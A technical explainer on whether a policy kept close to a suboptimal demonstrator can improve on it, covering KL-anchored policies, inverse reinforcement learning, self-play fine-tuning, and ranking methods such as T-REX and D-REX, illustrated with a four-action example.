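# How far a policy kept close to a suboptimal demonstrator can improve on it

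## The problem and the quantities it involves

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a person or program performing it. The demonstrator might be a driver, an operator steering a robot arm, or an old controller that a company wants to replace. Demonstrators make mistakes, and a system that copies them faithfully copies the mistakes too. A common remedy is to first estimate a reward from the recordings, which is a numerical score for what the demonstrator seems to be trying to achieve. The system then searches for behavior that scores higher while staying close to the recorded behavior. Staying close guards against errors in the estimated reward, but it also limits how much the system can improve on the demonstrator, in some cases to very little.

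### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's policy is π_D. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and the return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. The expected return J(π) averages this over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a navigation example in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any reward, so a policy that needs d steps has a return of γ^d. At γ = 0.9, a ten-step route has a return of 0.35 and a twenty-step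 route has a return of 0.12.

J here means expected return under the true reward, which is the measure by which people finally judge the result. The learner does not observe the true reward, and the inferred reward is the learner's estimate of it.

Behavior cloning uses no reward. It applies supervised learning to the recordings, with the state as input and the demonstrated action as output, so its target is π_D, including its mistakes. It can do well when most of the data come from an expert, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2023), but small copying errors can lead the learned policy into states missing from the recordings, where it errs more.

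Inverse reinforcement learning looks instead for a reward function that would explain the recorded choices. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), the appeal is that a model of the demonstrator's intention carries over to states the demonstrator never visited, and may support a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. However, many rewards explain the same behavior. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) treats ruling out such degenerate solutions as a practical problem that an algorithm has to solve. It also notes that the field typically assumes an optimal demonstrator, which conflicts with the aim of improving on the demonstrator.

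In offline optimization, the learner works only from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try an action to see what happens.

### An example with four actions

A single state and a single choice are enough to show most of what matters. The demonstrator picks among four actions:

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 |
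| D | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The demonstrator's average reward is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.568. It makes a systematic mistake by taking A twice as often as B, even though B has a higher reward, and recording more demonstrations would not correct this. It takes the best action, D, only 1% of the time. A learner that ranked the actions by how often the demonstrator takes them would order them A, B, C, D, while the correct order by reward is D, B, A, C.

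### The anchored objective and its solution

An optimizer picks the action with the highest estimate, and offline the estimates are worst for actions that rarely appear in the recordings. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how an action outside the data can receive a value that is far too high, an effect called extrapolation error. Inferred rewards have the same weakness. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) points out that in offline inverse reinforcement learning the demonstrator is the only source of data, so the reward estimate can be inaccurate wherever the demonstrator rarely goes. *CLARE* (2023) calls this reward extrapolation error. In 100 recordings of the four-action example, D appears once on average, and 37 percent of such sets do not contain it at all, so a learner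 has almost no evidence about it. Taking the maximum over such poor estimates favors the overestimates, which is how reward exploitation (a high inferred score without a real gain) begins. A learner with access to the environment would try the action and correct its estimate. Because an offline learner can't do this, the usual precaution is to stay near what the demonstrator did.

A standard way to do that is to subtract a penalty for distance. In a single state, the optimizer chooses π to maximize

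E_π[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_D), where KL(π ‖ π_D) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/π_D(a)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The constraint strength β is the minimum gain in expected reward that justifies each nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from one fact, that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Define

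π_β(a) = π_D(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π_D(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β · log(π_β(a)/π_D(a)) + β · log Z. Substitute this for r(a) in the objective and the π_D terms cancel, which leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the second term depends on π, and its best value is zero, which it reaches only when π = π_β. So π_β is the unique solution, and the objective there equals β · log Z. Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

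The anchored policy, then, is the demonstrator's policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in the reward. It is often easier to think in odds:

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = π_D(a)/π_D(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Two actions with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the demonstrator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for preserving variety. The policy approaches π_D as β grows, and concentrates on the best action that the demonstrator ever takes as β shrinks toward zero. As *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, an action with probability zero under π_D stays at zero for every β, since any multiple of zero is zero.

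Suppose the inferred reward in the example is exactly right, which is a generous assumption, and set β = 0.2. A falls from 60 percent to 29, B rises from 30 to 64, C drops from 9 to 1, and D climbs from 1 to 6. The expected reward is 0.720, at a divergence of 0.36 nats. D gets the largest multiplier but remains rare because it started so low. By the odds formula, B overtakes A once β is below 0.43, and D overtakes B only when β is below 0.059. A mild constraint is therefore enough for the policy to favor B, a familiar alternative, over the demonstrator's habitual A. Favoring D, the best action, takes a constraint about seven times weaker, so the inferred reward has to be trustworthy for an action with almost no data.

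In practice, the optimizer does not have π_D, only a reference policy that is usually a cloned copy of it. Prudencio and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can fail dramatically when the copy is wrong, for instance when someone fits a single-peaked model to a demonstrator with two distinct habits. A smooth copy may also give a little probability to actions the demonstrator never takes, and then the guarantee about zeros offers less protection than it appears to.

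### Advantage and the performance difference lemma

With more than one state, an action matters for where it leads as well as for what it pays at once. Let V_D(s) be the expected return from state s if the demonstrator acts from there on, and Q_D(s, a) the expected return from taking a first and then leaving everything to the demonstrator. The advantage is the difference:

Adv_D(s, a) = Q_D(s, a) − V_D(s).

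The advantage of an action a is how much better a is than the demonstrator's average choice in the same state. Averaged under the demonstrator's own probabilities, it is zero. In the example, the advantages are −0.068 for A, +0.232 for B, −0.368 for C and +0.432 for D. Prudencio and colleagues give the many-state version of the anchored solution, which has the same exponential form but uses an estimated advantage in place of the reward. In a single state, this substitution leaves the policy unchanged, because subtracting the demonstrator's average reward of 0.568 from every reward multiplies every term and Z by the same constant, which cancels.

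Advantages against the demonstrator add up to an exact account of any improvement. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what the literature now calls the performance difference lemma:

J(π) − J(π_D) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Adv_D(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π.

Here d_π is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The gain over the demonstrator is the discounted sum of the advantages that the new policy collects along its own path. The proof adjusts each reward in a run of the new policy by adding the discounted V_D of the next state and subtracting the V_D of the current one. On average, the adjusted reward is the advantage of the action. When the adjusted rewards are discounted and summed over the run, the adjustments cancel except for the V_D of the starting state. The sum is therefore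 the run's return minus the demonstrator's expected return from the same start. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective number of steps. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, so an average advantage of 0.01 per step gives a gain of 1.

The lemma uses d_π, the distribution of states that the new policy visits, but the recordings describe the states that the demonstrator visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. In one of their examples, a chain of states ends in a goal, and in each state two actions lead back and one leads forward. If the chain has about 50 states, a demonstrator that chooses actions uniformly at random takes around 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal, while a policy that always moves forward takes about 50. Recordings of any feasible length would contain no reward, so every estimated advantage would be zero.

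A policy whose actions stay close to π_D's drifts only slowly into different states, so advantages averaged over the recorded states remain a fair guide to the gain. This is a second reason to anchor the policy to π_D, besides errors in the reward. One-step improvement relies on it. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimate the demonstrator's values once and improve on them only once.

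The four-action example has only one state, so the lemma reduces to Σ_a π(a) · Adv_D(a). At β = 0.2, action B contributes 0.150 and action D contributes 0.025, while the probability still placed on A and C subtracts 0.023, for a total gain of 0.152.

### Four yardsticks for "better than the demonstrator"

When people report that a policy beats its demonstrator, they may mean any of several comparisons. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) separately defines having a higher expected return than the average of the recorded demonstrations and having a higher expected return than the best of them.

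The demonstrator's average return, 0.568 in the example, is the lowest meaningful baseline. An evaluator with 100 recordings could estimate it only with a standard error of about 0.018.

The best single demonstration is not a very stable standard, because it depends on the number of recordings as well as on the demonstrator. With ten recordings it is most likely a B, worth 0.8; with a hundred from the same demonstrator, there is a 63 percent chance that it is a D, worth 1.0. It also depends on luck. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 on a coin toss, the best recording of it has a reward of 2. No policy can match that on average if this action, with its expected reward of 1, is the best available. In tasks with many steps, a policy can exceed every recording without luck by joining the good first half of one run to the good second half of another. Prudencio and colleagues call this stitching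 and count it among the main reasons to prefer reinforcement learning over copying.

The best policy within the demonstrator's support uses only actions that the demonstrator takes with nonzero probability. In the example, it always plays D and earns 1.0. Working algorithms need some cutoff, and the definition in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes only actions whose probability exceeds a threshold ε. With ε = 0.05, D is excluded and the best remaining policy earns 0.8, so a fifth of the attainable reward depends on the engineer's choice of ε.

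The unrestricted optimum is the best that any policy could do. Kim and colleagues measure a demonstrator's suboptimality as its shortfall from this optimum, which is 0.432 in the example. Here the optimum matches the best policy within support only because the demonstrator takes the best action once in a hundred times. If there were a fifth action worth 1.2 that the demonstrator never took, the optimum would rise to 1.2 while the best policy within support stayed at 1.0. Lowering β would not close that gap, because the demonstrator gives the fifth action zero probability.

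The demonstrator's average cannot exceed the best policy within support, which cannot exceed the optimum. The best single demonstration has no fixed place in that order. How good a result looks depends on the baseline. At β = 0.2, the anchored policy in the example improves on the demonstrator's average by 27 percent and closes 35 percent of the gap to the optimum, but it still does worse than a policy that plays B every time.

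## First check: was the reward inferred by assuming the demonstrator is optimal?

At β = 0.2, the anchored policy in the four-action example earned 0.720, but only because its optimizer used the true reward. In practice the reward has to be inferred from the recordings, and every method of doing so assumes something about how the demonstrator's choices relate to its aims. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms assume the demonstrator is optimal, or optimal apart from a specific kind of randomness. If a method assumes an optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward provides no incentive to depart from what the demonstrator does. If it allows for randomness, optimizing the inferred reward shifts the policy toward whatever the demonstrator already does most often.

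### An optimal demonstrator leaves no room for improvement

Let r̂ be the inferred reward and Ĵ(π) the expected return of a policy π under r̂. If the method chose r̂ to make the demonstrator π_D optimal, then Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ(π_D) for every policy π. The anchored objective subtracts a penalty that is zero at π_D, so its value there is Ĵ(π_D). Any policy that behaves differently has a return no higher than that and also incurs a penalty, so its objective is lower. The solution is therefore π_D for every positive β, and a better optimizer only gets closer to it. The performance difference lemma gives the same result, since every advantage computed with r̂ is zero or negative and no path through the environment can produce a gain.

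Without the penalty, other policies may tie with the demonstrator on the inferred reward, and an optimizer may settle on one of them. That policy could have higher or lower true reward than the demonstrator, and we can't tell which from the inferred reward.

In the four-action example, the demonstrator takes every action some of the time. A mixture of actions is optimal only if each action in it is optimal, so a reward that makes this demonstrator optimal must give A, B, C and D the same value, even though the demonstrator takes A almost seven times as often as C. Equal rewards leave the odds between actions unchanged, so the anchored policy earns 0.568 at any β.

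Some methods avoid committing to a single reward and estimate all the rewards that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define the feasible reward set as every reward under which the demonstrator's expected return equals the highest return that any policy can reach. One member is always easy to write down for a demonstrator that never randomizes: 0 for the demonstrated action and −1 for anything else. Kim and colleagues describe the geometry of the set. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure d, the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action. Expected return is proportional to r · d, the sum over all pairs of reward times share. A reward r is feasible when

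r · (d_D − d) ≥ 0 for every occupancy measure d that some policy can produce,

where d_D is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Each alternative policy thus contributes one linear inequality, which requires the demonstrator to do at least as well.

Keeping the whole set of feasible rewards doesn't help a learner improve on the demonstrator. Any average of rewards that satisfy the inequalities also satisfies them, including a Bayesian average over the set. No policy beats the demonstrator under any reward the learner picks from the set or forms by averaging. The true reward belongs to the set only if the demonstrator is optimal. With a suboptimal demonstrator, more recordings make the estimate of the set more precise and exclude the true reward more firmly. Kim and colleagues get around this by loosening each inequality by a declared amount of suboptimality, which comes from outside the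 recordings.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reach a similar result for a common two-stage procedure. The first stage, maximum causal entropy inference, looks for a reward under which the demonstrator maximizes expected return plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that maximizes the same sum. Ho and Ermon prove that if the first stage can choose any reward function, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

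Ho and Ermon's proof starts with the problem of finding the most random policy among those with the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This problem contains no reward, and the demonstrator is the only candidate because an occupancy measure determines its policy. A standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, here one for each pair of state and action. The multiplier acts as a penalty for visiting the pair, or a bonus if it is negative, set so that the policy visits the pair as often as the demonstrator does. They show that the inferred rewards are these multipliers with the sign reversed. Optimizing a policy for the inferred rewards therefore solves the original problem and recovers the demonstrator.

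Exact matching is impractical with few recordings, because it rules out every action missing from the sample. Ho and Ermon therefore also analyze inference with a penalty on the reward function. The final policy then minimizes the distance between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, minus the entropy bonus, and the penalty determines how that distance is measured. This can produce a much better imitator than behavior cloning, but the policy is still trained to match the demonstrator.

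### Self-play fine-tuning

One method for training language models looks like self-improvement but has the same mathematical target. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which starts from a model that has already learned to copy a dataset of responses. In each round, the current model writes responses to prompts from the dataset. Training then raises the probability of the dataset's responses relative to the self-written ones, with a penalty for moving away from the current model. The resulting model writes the responses for the next round.

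The implied reward of a response is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new model and under the current one, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the process comes to rest only when the model reproduces the data distribution. If the model is flexible enough and each round finds the optimum, the update is

p_next ∝ p_current · (p_data / p_current)^(1/λ).

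At λ = 1 the model reaches p_data in a single round, and at larger values it approaches p_data over several rounds. The formula does not include the true reward. In the four-action example, a learner that starts by choosing uniformly at random earns 0.625, because it takes D a quarter of the time. One round at λ = 2 lowers its reward to 0.572, and further rounds lower it to the demonstrator's 0.568.

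Chen and colleagues nevertheless measured real gains. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller increases in each successive round. But these gains are relative to the model before SPIN. The dataset consisted of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so a small model could improve a good deal by imitating them more closely. Chen and colleagues write that the fixed target distribution limits performance.

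*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that a variant of SPIN with a linear loss and fresh samples from the current model has the same expected update as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is behavior cloning for language models. The model's own responses add a term equivalent to giving every sample the same reward, and a constant reward doesn't change the policy on average.

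### Noisy rationality makes habits stronger

Most methods soften the optimality assumption and suppose that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature α. The value assumes optimal behavior from then on. Maximum causal entropy inference uses a closely related model, and in a single state the two are the same: π_D(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/α). Taking logarithms gives the inferred reward,

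r̂(a) = α · log π_D(a) + constant.

With α = 1, and leaving out the constant, the inferred rewards in the example are −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B, −2.41 for C and −4.61 for D. This ranks the actions by frequency, so D, the best action, comes last. Kim and colleagues note that fitting a reward by likelihood tends to assign higher values to frequent actions even when they are not optimal.

If the optimizer now uses the same entropy bonus as the inference, it returns π_D, as in Ho and Ermon's result. Anchoring to π_D has a different effect. The anchored solution multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by exp(r̂(a)/β), which here equals π_D(a)^(α/β) up to a constant, so

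π(a) ∝ π_D(a)^(1 + α/β).

The demonstrator's frequencies enter twice, once through the anchor and once through the reward. With α = β = 1, the optimizer squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This makes A even more likely and nearly eliminates the best action. A rises from 0.60 to 0.786, while B falls from 0.30 to 0.196, C from 0.09 to 0.018, and D from 0.01 to 0.0002. The average inferred reward rises from −0.93 to −0.68, but the average true reward falls from 0.568 to 0.554.

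The loss is small at β = 1 because squaring also removes most of C, which really is a bad action. A weaker constraint increases the loss. At β = 0.2 the exponent is 6, and the policy takes A 98 percent of the time and earns 0.505. With the correct reward, the policy earned 0.720 at the same constraint strength.

This operation, called sharpening in the literature on language models, can also help. If the demonstrator had taken B 60 percent of the time and A 30 percent, squaring would have raised the true average from 0.658 to 0.731. The learner does the same arithmetic in both cases, because the two sets of recordings contain the same frequencies under different labels. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the demonstrator's most common choice is a good one, and the learner can't determine that from the frequencies.

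Much the same is true of tasks with many steps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) characterizes all the rewards that could have produced a given entropy-maximizing policy, and finds one for each possible value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, except in states it never visits and on actions it never takes in the states it does visit. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel over any run and the ranking of policies stays the same. Within the recorded environment, then, the inferred reward is still essentially log π_D, and an optimizer that maximizes it searches for the runs the demonstrator would be most likely to produce.

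Researchers have tried this reward on language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that if a model's training text is treated as near-optimal demonstrations, a reward can be derived from the model's own output scores, and that this reward is equivalent in form to the log-probability of each token. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on good writing, then trained it further with its own log-probabilities as the reward. They show that, without a penalty, the optimal policy always chooses the most probable next token. During training, the model's writing became more predictable, less varied and thinner in content, which they call triviality bias.

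Even so, its scores rose on eight of nine writing measures, and in a parallel experiment the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1 to 48.9. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proposes a condition for gains like these: the responses a model is most certain of must also be its best. That seems plausible in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but less so for a demonstrator that regularly repeats the same mistake.

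### What a model of the demonstrator's mistakes contributes

If how often the demonstrator takes each action doesn't distinguish its good habits from its bad ones, the learner needs a model of the demonstrator's mistakes to tell them apart. Paul Christiano makes this argument in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It still has to work out what the person wants. The table already predicts the person's behavior perfectly, but perfect prediction only lets the learner mimic the person. To do better, it needs some account of which parts of the behavior are errors.

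The four-action example shows how much depends on that account. Suppose the demonstrator sometimes acts by reflex and otherwise chooses with Boltzmann noise at α = 1. Each row of the table below reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly, and the same optimizer then uses each inferred reward at β = 1.

| Assumed mistakes | Actions ranked by inferred reward | True average after optimization |
|---|---|---|
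| Noise only | A, B, C, D | 0.554 |
| Noise, and a reflex that produces A in half of all choices | B, A, C, D | 0.656 |
| Noise, and a reflex that produces B in a quarter of all choices | A, C, B, D | 0.506 |

In the second row, reflex accounts for 0.50 of A's 0.60. The remaining choices favor B, so the optimizer chooses B. The third row has the same form and fits equally well, but the resulting policy does worse than the demonstrator. More recordings of this choice would not distinguish the three rows.

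Christiano accepts that inference can work in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks writing down a good error model is unlikely to be easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior, but he does not prove that it can't be done.

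*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves part of this formally. It models a person as a reward and a planner, which is a function that maps a reward to a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward. Watching an optimal agent in many environments reduces the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, but it need not reduce this one, because a planner can be irrational in a different way in each environment.

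Preferring the simplest explanation of the demonstrator's behavior doesn't identify its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. If a demonstrator always chooses A, it could be a planner that always outputs A with a reward of zero everywhere, a perfect maximizer with a reward for choosing A, or a perfect minimizer with a penalty for choosing A. A short program can build each of these from the policy itself, so all three are close to the simplest explanations possible. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues an aim badly from one who pursues its opposite.

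The theorems depend on the programming language, because program length does. They hold for "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would endorse is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they label this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, such as the amount of detail needed to describe how a known bias varies from one product to another. They also allow no evidence other than the observed policy. They conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they note that people seem to share many of these when they judge one another. Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal is also a way to choose among the explanations, and it selects one in which the demonstrator makes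 no mistakes.

Assuming a specific bias can do better, as an example from Steinhardt and Evans shows. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days of waiting, a model in which she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs too much weight, and infers the strength of this tendency along with her preferences. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring. It can explain her procrastination as a mistake because Steinhardt and Evans built that possibility into it. They also warn against choosing between such models by predictive accuracy. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly.

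### When inverse reinforcement learning does beat its demonstrator

Against all this stands the fact that inverse reinforcement learning sometimes produces a policy better than its demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* gives a condition that guarantees it. The demonstrator's shortfall from the true optimum must be larger than

ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

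where ε is the largest error of the inferred reward in any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's behavior is from that of the truly optimal policy. At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 per state makes the second term 0.2.

A reward inferred by assuming optimality cannot meet this condition. Under such a reward, the truly optimal policy does no better than the demonstrator. Switching from the inferred to the true reward changes each policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the gap between them under the true reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), but the condition requires a larger gap. A reward that makes a badly suboptimal demonstrator look optimal must therefore be badly wrong somewhere. If a method reliably beats its demonstrator, it is worth looking for the further assumption that made this possible.

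The assumption is often a restriction on the reward. Suppose a designer assumes the reward in the four-action example is a weighted sum of speed and safety, with unknown positive weights, and B scores higher than A on both. Moving probability from A to B then raises the reward for every allowed choice of weights, however often the demonstrator took A. No allowed reward makes the demonstrator optimal, so the argument about optimality no longer applies. In 2008, Syed and Schapire proved more generally that a learner can outperform the demonstrator if it knows which features raise the reward and which lower it.

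Their method treats learning as a game. The learner looks for the policy with the best worst-case margin over the demonstrator, and an adversary picks the allowed reward least favorable to that policy. Copying the demonstrator guarantees a margin of zero, so the solution is never worse than the demonstrator if the true reward is among those allowed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through such a game for a driving policy learned from highway footage, and the learned policy outperforms the driver. It attributes the gain to the learner using prior knowledge about the reward and partly ignoring the suboptimal driver. If the designer gets the sign of a feature wrong, the same procedure can produce a policy worse than the demonstrator.

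Ho and Ermon list the same restriction as a drawback because the learned policy generally fails to copy the demonstrator's behavior when the allowed rewards are too few to explain it. But this failure may let the policy improve on the demonstrator, provided that the unexplained behavior consists of mistakes.

The restriction can also be implicit. Swamy and colleagues prove that, without a reference policy and with exact optimization, learning a reward first and then a policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, provided the reward model can express exactly what the policy model can. In their summarization experiments, learning a reward first nevertheless worked better. Their preferred explanation is that training finds simple rewards more easily than complicated ones, which narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. A reward model much smaller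 than the policy model worked almost as well, which fits this explanation. Their data were comparisons between pairs of summaries, so the learner had direct evidence about which outputs were worse. With plain demonstrations, a preference for simple rewards helps only if the demonstrator's mistakes are harder to express as a reward than its aims are, and a habit as regular as always preferring A is very easy to express.

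Methods based on noisy rationality can outperform the demonstrator when its errors are scattered and its most common choice is right, which is also why sharpening sometimes works. They rely on the extra assumption that mistakes behave like random noise and average out.

Finally, the reward may be used in a new environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that meets intersections its demonstrator never visited. The optimality argument applies only to the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. In a new environment, the demonstrator's policy may be far from optimal even under the inferred reward, leaving room to improve on it.

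The result then depends on how the reward extends to unfamiliar situations. Suppose the recordings show a driver who always commutes over a certain bridge, and the bridge closes. A reward for reaching the office early explains the recordings, and an optimizer can use it to find a detour. A reward of 0 for each recorded turn and −1 for any other turn explains them equally well, but it penalizes every detour. The designer therefore has to choose between them, usually by allowing only rewards that depend on things like arrival time. The baseline in such a test is also worth checking, because it is often a copy of the recorded policy, which still heads for the bridge, whereas the driver would have found a way around.

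## Second check: what else tells mistakes from aims?

A learner meant to beat its demonstrator needs information that action frequencies do not contain. Researchers have obtained this information from prior knowledge of the reward, rankings of the recordings, differences between demonstrators, tasks whose reward is already known, and knowledge of the demonstrator's equipment. Someone has to vouch for it, because the recordings alone cannot confirm it.

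### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use knowledge of whether each feature raises or lowers reward, as described under the first check, to find the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the demonstrator. Suppose the features are speed and safety, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the demonstrator averages 0.5 on both. A policy that averages 0.6 on both beats the demonstrator by 0.1 whatever the weights are. A policy that averages 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for safety does 0.1 worse than the demonstrator if only safety matters, so their method would choose the first policy over the second.

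The learner finds such a policy by playing a repeated game with an algorithm called multiplicative weights. In each round it plans for the current weights, and an adversary shifts weight toward the features on which the learner's lead over the demonstrator is smallest. The average of the learner's policies over many rounds approaches the best worst-case margin. Syed and Schapire point out that the method works even without a demonstrator, because the signs determine the direction of improvement and the recordings only set the baseline.

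We can identify a mistake from the signs of the weights only if some policy does better on every feature that might matter. A driver who gives up far too much safety for a little speed is also making a mistake, but some allowed weights justify that trade, so the worst-case margin may be zero.

### Ranking the recordings

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from recordings ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts it so that the better of two recordings has the higher total. If R̂ is the total inferred reward of a recording or a clip from it, the loss for one pair is

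−log [exp(R̂_better) / (exp(R̂_better) + exp(R̂_worse))].

In the four-action example, if someone ranks a recording of B above a recording of A, the learner has a reason to prefer B, even though the demonstrator takes A twice as often. But a ranking covers only what the recordings contain, so if D never appears, its inferred reward depends on how the network happens to generalize.

In the original experiments, the demonstrators were game-playing agents at various stages of training, and their recordings were ranked by true game score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0 against the best recording's 13,235. Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from crowd workers, which agreed with the true scores on 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.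 In a simulated walking task, it tolerated about 15 percent of pairs being ranked wrongly. The errors in these tests were mostly scattered, but a ranker who shares the demonstrator's mistaken preference for A will rank A above B every time, so more rankings from that person won't help.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* uses noise instead of a human to produce the rankings. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then runs the clone at increasing noise levels, where the noise level is the probability of choosing an action at random. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and trains a reward on these rankings with the T-REX loss. This assumes that the clone is better than a random policy and that adding noise makes it worse.

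A simplified analysis in the paper shows when that holds. If there are n actions, only one of them is best, and the clone picks it with probability q in every state, the chance of a suboptimal action is

(1 − q)(1 − p) + p(n − 1)/n.

The chance of a suboptimal action increases with noise only if q is greater than 1/n. In the four-action example, q is 0.01 and n is 4, so full noise lowers that chance from 0.99 to 0.75. It also raises the average reward from 0.568 to 0.625. D-REX would rank these policies in the wrong order.

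For a single choice, adding noise gives no information beyond the demonstrator's action frequencies, even when the demonstrator is better than random. Suppose D-REX compares runs of a perfect clone with runs of a fully random policy. It then ranks action a above action b π_D(a)/π_D(b) times as often as it ranks b above a. The loss is lowest when r̂(a) = log π_D(a) + constant, the same reward that noisy rationality gives at α = 1.

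Tasks with many steps provide more evidence for telling mistakes from aims, because a mistake affects the states that come after it. If a player occasionally lets the ball past the paddle, noise makes this happen more often, so D-REX gives low reward to the states that follow. An optimizer can then avoid those states more reliably than the player did. But a bad habit that the player never breaks appears most clearly in the runs with the least noise, so D-REX treats its results as desirable. D-REX can therefore correct mistakes that resemble noise, and the partly trained agents in its experiments may well have made many such mistakes.

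In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, D-REX beat the best recording in eight of the nine tasks. The table shows scores for the Atari games, which T-REX was also tested on, though with different recordings. The last column is a control in which the agent received a reward of 1 at every time step and learned nothing from the recordings.

| Game | Best recording for T-REX | T-REX | Best recording for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
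|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

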